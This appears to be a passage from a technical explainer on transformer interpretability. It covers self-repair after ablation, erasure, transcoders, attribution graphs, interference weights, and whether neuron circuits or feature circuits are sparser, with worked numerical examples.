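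For most layers and prompts, the replacement did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct contribution alone would have done, even though it can also disrupt the layers that follow. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, replacing one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less.

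At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in how much the later layers compensated, and almost all of that compensation came from MLPs. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

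### Single heads on ordinary text

Replacing a whole layer on factual prompts is a drastic change on a narrow set of texts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced single heads on general text. They tested several Pythia and GPT-2 models and Llama-7B, in most cases on a million tokens of the Pile. Each replacement came from an unrelated passage, so the head's direct effect fell to roughly zero. They defined

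$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} ,$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, self-repair could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's entire direct effect on another, so that replacing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

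Some of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation. Heads in Pythia's last layer also showed self-repair, and only this step follows them because Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling described earlier enlarges the remaining contributions. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale fell on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest when its output was replaced with its output from another text, 99% when it was replaced with an average, and 100% when it was replaced with zero.

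Rushing and Nanda give a figure of about 30% for the self-repair due to normalisation, but they express it as a share of two different quantities. In their measurement it is a share of the head's direct effect, while in their discussion "up to around 30%" is a share of the self-repair. If self-repair offsets half of the direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the self-repair. They also limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, which removes negative values and so raises the average. They describe the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

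In the other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified, a few MLP neurons normally subtract part of what a head added, and subtract less when the head is gone. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 often made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect, on more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. The neurons that compensate vary from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly and largely cancel each other, so looking only at the neurons that compensate most misses many changes in both directions.

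Nobody removes a model's heads during normal use, so self-repair must have some other explanation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers do similar work on a running guess, and that a head does its job only if the stream indicates that the job still needs doing. In support, they note that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, and that these heads begin copying on the Mary-and-John task when they receive the earlier stream that the name movers read. But they saw no sign of self-repair for previous-token and induction heads, so the idea covers only some components.

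### Erasure and memory management

A component that writes the negative of an earlier term erases it. Elhage and colleagues expected something like this because many components share a narrow stream. In GPT-2 small, 46,080 neurons and attention channels write to a stream 768 numbers wide. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares the stream to memory and suggests that some components free up space in it. It mentions neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and heads that attend mostly to the current token and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues. Such a head writes back roughly the negative of part of what it reads. The paper presents these patterns in the weights only as hints that components erase information.

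Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one case through a whole model, a four-layer transformer with a stream 512 numbers wide. To measure how much of a term $b$ is present in a vector $v$, they used the projection ratio

$$\frac{v\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2} ,$$

which is 1 if the term is fully present and 0 if nothing of it remains along its own direction. They computed it for every component's output at every later point in the stream, on 300 texts.

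Head 0.2 stood out because its ratio stayed close to 1 from when it wrote its term in layer 0 until the end of layer 1, and then the attention heads of layer 2 reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they typically removed about 91% of its term.

Janiak and colleagues tested whether these heads were responding to head 0.2, or merely happened to point the other way, by subtracting head 0.2's term from their value inputs alone. The ratio after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91. This is good evidence of a causal link through V-composition.

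Erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading because the method scores the component that writes a term and the one that erases it separately. If a later component in the toy case erased 90% of the head's term (2, 1), it would add (−1.8, −0.9). With the output direction (1, 1) and no normalisation, the head's projection is 3 and the eraser's is −2.7. Both projections are correct, but they sum to 0.3, so someone who looks only at the head would overestimate its effect tenfold. In the four-layer model, the part of the layer-2 heads' output that depended on head 0.2 cancelled about 61% of that head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the top two tokens.

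Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which head 0.2 would look important. One describes something in a cupboard and ends "either on the top or on the", and the model prefers "bottom" to "top" as the next word. By direct attribution, head 0.2 contributed a sizeable share of this preference. When they fed the head unrelated text instead, its share stayed about the same, so it did not depend on the cupboard text. The shares of other large contributors changed a great deal.

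The conclusion that the head does not contribute directly to the prediction goes a little too far, because the head's term is still in the final sum and its share of that sum is exact. The prompts show that this share doesn't depend on the text, but a constant bias would give the same result without any erasure. The evidence for erasure comes from the experiment on the value inputs, which covers one head in one small model.

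Erasure also accounts for some of the self-repair above. If the eraser in the toy case writes −0.9 times whatever the head writes, removing the head, whose direct effect is 3, also removes the eraser's −2.7. The projection therefore falls by only 0.3, even though no other component replaces the head.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is usually the release of an opposition that was already there before the ablation, although the name "backup" suggests a component that stays idle until another one fails. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict.

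Instead of deleting these core neurons, they changed them by degrees. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves a neuron's value unchanged, −1 gives it the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

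Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those contributed more as the core's signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma went from −2.1, working against the verdict, to +3.9 as the signal weakened and reversed. The responses were typically close to linear, since lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 typically predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ to within 9% of each component's range. If a component switches on when the signal fails, its contribution should instead stay flat and then bend.

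The gradual response is more informative than the negative slope, since any component that contributes more when the core is weaker has a negative slope, including a true reserve. The straight line between −1 and 1 is evidence against a sudden switch in that range, though the response levels off beyond −1. Zero ablation can amount to a dose far outside this range, and the dose differs for each prompt. That may explain part of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda saw, but a true-or-false task can't show what happens on ordinary text.

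Ahmad and colleagues also say that self-repair has a single explanation after all, but their evidence is narrower than that claim. They selected components by their effect on words such as "true" and "false". In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line.

They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation. This doesn't contradict the 30% from 2024, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the stream, while removing a whole head usually does. Gong and colleagues tested the backup heads more directly by freezing the normalisation scale. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling isn't the main reason these heads become important.

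The eight backup heads also differ from one another. Wang and colleagues chose them because their direct effects were large after the knockout. Only four behaved much like name movers, and when Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects, three of those four mattered just as much with the name movers present as without them. These three seem to be extra name movers rather than backups. The total effects of other heads did change when the name movers were removed. Head 10.2's rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The change in head 11.2 is more consistent with a head that normally opposes the answer than with a dormant backup.

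### Removing components in groups

The obvious reply to all this is to remove several components together. For more than two components, the joint effect of removing a set $M$ is a sum of interactions over all its non-empty subsets:

$$\Delta_M = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq M} I_T .$$

For a single component, $I_T$ is the effect of removing it. The formula is exact, but it has too many terms to measure. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so researchers remove groups they already believe share a role.

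Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the heads into the 26 in the Mary-and-John circuit and the other 118. They patched heads by replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with three unrelated names. Patching the circuit alone lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other heads alone lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than patching the circuit alone. The other heads therefore raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is patched. Patching either group alone would not reveal this reversal.

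*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) treats the name movers, backups and negative heads of this circuit as three groups. Removing the name movers alone lowered the margin by about 0.30, but their interaction with the negative heads was 1.83. A model with no interactions still explained about 75% of the variance in the results, so additivity is a usable first approximation here. Pairwise interactions did not account for everything left over, since a three-way interaction also remained. It was 0.32 when the heads' outputs were replaced with average values and 0.60 when they were replaced with zeros.

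Group removal tests a fixed set of components, so it can't separate the effects of the set's members or find a component that the analyst left out. To look beyond the fixed set, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head in addition to a set already removed, then subtract the size of that head's effect in the intact model. The heads whose effects grow most are the likely backups.

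With the name movers removed, this ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In eight other models, the selected heads always completed a copying circuit better than random heads did, but they outperformed the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

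The method still tests one candidate at a time, so it misses backups that can replace each other. If the capped reader had a third term, $\min(a + b + c, 1)$, with every term equal to 1, then after $a$ is removed, removing either $b$ or $c$ alone would change nothing because the other is enough. Both would score zero. Testing pairs fails too, because the output drops only when all three terms are removed.

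Another option is to average a component's effect over many possible sets of other missing components, a method Gong and colleagues cite as Neuron Shapley. This gives each term one half for both readers in the table. The halves add up to the correct total, but they no longer distinguish a reader that needs both terms from one for which either is enough.

### Comparing effects and freezing later components

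One can measure a component's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole in fewer runs by subtracting its denoising effect from its noising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for all 144 heads. Replacing name mover 9.9 in the normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while restoring it in the corrupted run added 2.58. It ranked twelfth among the heads by noising effect and first by denoising effect. However, eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads fell out of the top 26 when ranked by denoising, because they depend on a repetition that the corrupted text lacks.

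According to Gong and colleagues, Hang Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in 2025 to recover redundant paths that standard searches miss. But the difference between the two effects treats the rest of the model as one block, so it doesn't show which component is responsible. The difference also depends on the corrupted text. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted text swapped the two names, and 0.51 when it replaced them with three unrelated names.

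Comparing direct with total effects, as in the Hydra and Pile experiments, shows how much the later components respond overall. The direct effect holds all of them fixed, along with the normalisation scale, so the gap between the two effects is a net figure. If one later component compensates by 0.5 and another breaks down, making the total effect 0.5 larger, the gap is zero. The comparison also has the same limitations as direct logit attribution for early layers and other token positions.

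Freezing later components at their original outputs can show which of them contribute to the repair. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When they instead froze the eight heads they had selected with their own ranking, it fell by 0.90, so the original list of backups probably omits some heads that repair this behaviour.

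A frozen component can't respond to the removal, and that includes responses that are part of its normal work. It also keeps adding a term that it computed from a stream that no longer exists. The capped reader shows where this leads, because one can build it from the two terms and a threshold neuron that subtracts the excess:

$$\min(a+b,\,1) = a + b - \max(0,\,a+b-1) .$$

With both terms present, the neuron subtracts 1. If we freeze it at that value, removing either term lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the effects add up. But the output after both removals is then −1, which the unfrozen reader never produces with any combination of the two terms.

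## Splitting components into neurons and features

An attention head or an MLP is a coarse unit for a circuit, because one component can do unrelated jobs on different texts. The sum allows a finer division, and an MLP splits most easily. Write $w_k$ for the row of the MLP's first matrix that belongs to neuron $k$, and $v_k$ for the matching column of the second matrix. Then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_2 + \sum_k n_k\,v_k , \qquad n_k = \sigma(w_k\cdot x + b_{1,k}) .$$

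The neuron's activation $n_k$ is a single number that changes with the text, while its output vector $v_k$ is fixed. In the toy case, the one neuron has an activation of 3 and an output vector of (0, 1), so the MLP's term is (0, 3). The gated MLPs in Llama 3 compute each activation by multiplying two numbers, but they still multiply the result by a fixed vector.

Splitting an MLP into neurons is as exact as splitting an attention layer into heads. Neurons in the same MLP don't take each other's output as input, so each has its own term in the stream and its own edges. With the normalisation scale frozen, neuron $k$ adds $n_k\,(v_k\cdot w_j)$ to the input of a later neuron $j$, where $n_k$ is neuron $k$'s activation and $v_k\cdot w_j$ is a virtual weight.

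### More features than dimensions

Neurons are hard to interpret because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, gives the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

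The residual stream also has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own orthogonal direction. In GPT-2 small, at most 768 directions in the stream can be orthogonal to each other, far fewer than the number of neurons, so most neurons' output vectors must overlap with others.

A two-dimensional residual stream with three features illustrates the drawback of overlap. The features lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 0) is meant to detect the first feature.

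| Active features | Neuron's input | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The neuron works correctly when only one feature is active at a time. When two are active, it underestimates the first, and when three are active, it doesn't detect the first at all. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one text.

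Features interfere less in a wider stream. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small. If $m$ other features are active with a strength of 1, a component reading one feature picks up random interference of about $\sqrt{m/d}$. This is 0.36 for 100 active features, and for 1,000 it exceeds the signal.

### Transcoders

If concepts are spread over neurons, one can try to learn a better set of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for a single vector, such as the stream after some layer, by learning to rebuild it as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. An SAE describes what the stream contains at one point, but not how an MLP turns one set of features into another.

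Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a circuit edge from an SAE feature before an MLP to one after it runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its strength changes from text to text. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, but not whether English surnames also activate it or whether Polish ones always do.

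A transcoder is a trained substitute for the MLP itself. It has the same form as an MLP with one hidden layer, but with many more hidden units:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = b + \sum_i z_i\,d_i .$$

Each unit is a feature with an input vector $e_i$, an output vector $d_i$ and an activation $z_i$. Training goes as follows.

1. Run the original model on a large amount of text, and record what the MLP takes in and what it outputs.
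2. Give the transcoder the same inputs.
3. Adjust its weights to minimise

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term of this loss penalises differences from the real MLP. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any given text. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of the MLP.

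Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. With the same number of active features, swapping in a transcoder raised the model's prediction error no more than swapping in an SAE, and sometimes less. They tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They also judged 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

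### The edge between two features

Suppose an earlier transcoder contains feature $s$, and a later one contains feature $t$. The stream at the later layer is a sum that includes $z_s d_s$. Feature $t$ multiplies the stream by its input vector $e_t$, and that product splits by term as before, so the contribution from $s$ is

$$e_t\cdot(z_s\,d_s) = z_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t) .$$

The contribution is $z_s$ times the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$. The factor $z_s$ depends on the text, while the dot product depends only on the trained weights and is a virtual weight between the features. For example, if $d_s$ is (0, 2), $e_t$ is (1, 1) and $z_s$ is 1.5, the dot product is 2 and the contribution is 1.5 × 2 = 3.

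A feature can also reach another token position through an attention head. If the head gives the earlier position a weight of $A$, the contribution becomes

$$z_s\,A\,\big(e_t\cdot W_{OV}\,d_s\big) .$$

For example, suppose the head's OV matrix swaps the two coordinates and $A$ is 0.6. Then $W_{OV}d_s$ is (2, 0), and the contribution is 1.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.8.

These contributions are linear only if the attention weights and the normalisation scale are frozen at their recorded values. The MLPs don't need freezing because the transcoders replace them. Even then, the contributions add up only to the feature's input, before its ReLU. If they sum to 2 and the bias is −3, the feature stays off whatever the separate contributions were. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to image models and makes much the same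 assumptions, treating feature contributions as approximately additive and LayerNorm as linear scaling.

Because part of each edge is independent of the text, an analyst can learn about a feature without looking at examples. Multiplying every token's embedding by one GPT-2 feature's input vector gave the highest scores to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues went further and traced the inputs of a layer-8 feature without looking at the texts. They found contributions from features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside academic citations, and the texts that activated it most confirmed the guess.

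"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" also revisited the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. It kept only the transcoder features or neurons of the layer 10 MLP that varied most across the task's prompts, and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units kept, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all the year tokens about equally, made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP. Setting units to zero may also favour the transcoder, since its features are usually zero anyway, while GPT-2's neurons usually are not.

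### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's version of this method uses cross-layer transcoders. A feature still takes its input from the stream at one layer, but it has a separate output vector for the MLP in that layer and each later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output in layer $l$ therefore includes features from all layers up to $l$:

$$\hat m_l = \sum_{k\le l} D_{k\to l}\,z_k ,$$

where $z_k$ lists the feature activations in layer $k$ and the columns of $D_{k\to l}$ are their output vectors for layer $l$. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a research model with 18 layers.

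Swapping the features in for all the MLPs at once gives a "replacement model". The largest one for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on a token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so this isn't the rate for ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. The estimate of each MLP's output was off by about 11.5% on average, by a normalised measure, and such errors compound from layer to layer.

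A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the difference between each real MLP output and its estimate back in as a constant vector. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales. The activations and logits then match the original model's exactly on that prompt. Because the correction forces this match, it isn't evidence that the features compute the MLP outputs in the same way as the MLPs.

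An attribution graph describes this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the corrections (called error nodes) and the most likely next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t} ,$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from the output vectors of $s$ to the input vector of $t$, along the stream and through heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input, before its threshold.

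Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a made-up organisation, the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, a path runs from each of the last three words of the name to features that promote that word's initial in the right place. Those features feed into others that promote "DA" and "DAG". Features for being inside an acronym also add directly to the logit.

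Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node to sum to one. A node with incoming edges of 3 and −1 gives them shares of 0.75 and 0.25. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and the total over paths of every length is

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I-P)^{-1} - I ,$$

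with $P$ for the matrix of shares. The program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten. For another invented acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes.

When edges are ranked by absolute value, two large edges that cancel each other will both rank as important. Oskin objected to counts of components for the same reason.

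### Checking a graph against the model

The graph describes a substitute for the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original. They multiply a feature's activation by some factor, often −1, and add the resulting change to the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They fix the MLP outputs within that range, so nothing there can respond to the change. They also keep the attention weights frozen.

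In the acronym example, reversing the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicts. Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 is a clearer case. One group of paths in the graph works out the last digit, and others estimate the size of the sum. When the experimenters reversed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed in the 90s, but its last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for a second number ending in 9 should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

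These checks are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention frozen, a direct edge between two features will almost certainly pass, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that defined the edge. The real test is whether the effect continues from the second feature to a third and on to the output. The researchers also chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features well beyond zero to change the answer.

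Broader measurements gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. Disturbing the original model and its substitute in the same way produced changes that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The agreement got much worse over several layers, so a graph is a more reliable guide to the next step in a computation than to the end of a long chain of steps.

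Some of the disagreement may come from the cross-layer design. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders give a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaces the chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. The result is much easier to read, but the original model may pass the information along step by step. In that case, interrupting a middle layer would break the chain in the original model, but the substitute's layer 1 features would still reach the later layers.

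### What the graphs leave out

An error node has edges going out but none coming in. If a feature receives 2 units of input from another feature, 1 from a token and 2 from an error node, 3 of the 5 units can be traced back towards the prompt, and the 2 from the error node are unexplained. For one prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to tokens when the graph was built with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders. The rest started at error nodes.

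Unusual text makes this worse. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capital letters in a request for malware, which Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention hides a different part of the computation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". This is induction, but the only edges of interest in the graph run from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The graph omits the matching step, which happens in the attention scores. The early analysis of two-layer models explained more in this case.

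The same gap can make a graph nearly useless. When Haiku is asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options, it answers "B", and the graph traces this to the "B" in the question. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further experiments suggested that a few features mark the correct option and that attention then locates it, but Ameisen and colleagues describe parts of this account as conjecture.

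Inactive features are missing too. In Haiku, features for known people suppress features that lead the model to decline to answer. When this works, the suppressed features have zero activation and don't appear, even though the model answers partly because they are inactive.

### Interference weights

Attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time. The virtual weights between features don't depend on the prompt, so in principle they could describe the whole model at once, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to interpret. Many of the largest weights connected features with no obvious relation, and a sizeable share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

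They suspected interference. All features pass through the same narrow stream, so their vectors overlap and produce virtual weights that serve no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a trained transformer small enough to measure them directly. It has one layer, four heads, no normalisation, a stream 256 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and logits, which expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights.

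Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The model has read as far as "IN" and correctly predicts "E". Its logits are the sum of a direct path from the current token and position, an attention path and an MLP path. None of the three puts "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score. With invented numbers, the sum could look like this:

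| Path | E | Mrs | ely | ATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| MLP | 3 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Sum | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Anyone who interpreted the paths separately by their top tokens would get three wrong answers. Looking at single weights is no safer. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training text. (The direct path as a whole favours " Mrs" because it also includes the position.)

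Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much the prediction error rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, they estimate effectiveness as

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big] ,$$

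where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to the token and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. A large weight has little effect if the token has almost no chance whenever the source is active. Take two weights whose sources are equally active, with $s = 1$. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 13,000 times as much.

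For the same kind of weight, removal changes the error at one position by

$$\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct next token,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm is negative for any positive weight from an active source. If the token is never correct, the second part is always zero, and removing the weight always helps. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is therefore certainly harmful on the training text. It does little damage because other paths lower the same logit, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking those weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations in capitals.

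The size of a weight is sometimes informative. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text promote Chinese punctuation and characters, and these weights are helpful. But the largest weights from a feature that responds to the ends of French words go to fragments of Arabic script, and these are ineffective or harmful.

A third feature shows that even a real connection can be hard to interpret alone. It activates on line breaks in computer code, but its direct weight from the line-break token is small. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but the position inputs that arrive directly nearly cancel those that arrive through attention. The important weights are strongly negative ones from other whitespace tokens. They stop the feature from activating on those tokens, where attention provides an input similar to the one at line breaks.

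Across the whole model, almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the best of them had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. Weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the prediction error by about 0.01 nats, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07 nats.

That still leaves about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these values were tiny. The top 2.4% accounted for 90% of the total benefit. Keeping only those would leave about 8 million weights, which is still nearly three times the model's original parameter count. Removing many weights together can also have effects that the separate measurements miss. Turner and colleagues conclude that better units would help more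 than a better way of ranking these weights.

Measuring helpfulness takes a great deal of text, so larger models need a less demanding test. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. This removes many odd connections but hides some important ones. A strong negative weight may keep its target switched off whenever the source is active, so the two features are rarely active together and the product is small.

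### Whether features beat neurons

Training all these features is worthwhile only if they give smaller or more accurate circuits than the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They used sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb has to agree with "managers" and not "athlete". They ranked the neurons or features on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs.

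They argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to treat the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. These coordinates have no preferred axes, for the same reason that the stream has none. The activations $n_k$ do have preferred axes, and using them made circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness.

Ranking units by integrated gradients still gave SAE features a small lead over neurons, but ranking them by RelP removed it. RelP uses a single backward pass with frozen attention weights and normalisation scales, and it treats each neuron's nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant. Llama's function is $x$ times a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. At $x = 1$ that number is 0.73, which RelP uses as the slope, although the true slope is 0.93. RelP's slope is therefore wrong for small changes, but multiplying it by the input gives exactly the neuron's output,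 so the contributions add up. With this ranking, about 200 neurons came close to reproducing the full model's preference, as few units as the SAE circuits needed.

Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error and requires no training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. Arora and colleagues object that *Circuit Tracing* compared its features only with neurons whose weaker activations had been set to zero, so it didn't show how well neurons would do with all their activations kept.

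The result is good evidence that neuron circuits need not be large, but the task was simple and used fixed templates. The test replaced only neurons, so all the attention heads kept working normally. The circuit was also much less compact in edges than in neurons, needing about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand, either. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores in the chat version of Llama when they asked which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is striking because researchers often dismiss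 neurons as uninterpretable, but it explains little about the 234 neurons left out of the diagram.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Tigges and colleagues report evidence of sparse computation by neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

None of this shows whether features or neurons give smaller circuits than whole heads and MLPs, because the units differ so much in size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 heads and MLPs in Gemma-2-2B but 239,616 neurons. In its experiments with SAE features, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features could receive a score on a single example. A circuit of 200 units would include less than 0.1% of the model's neurons but most of its heads and MLPs.
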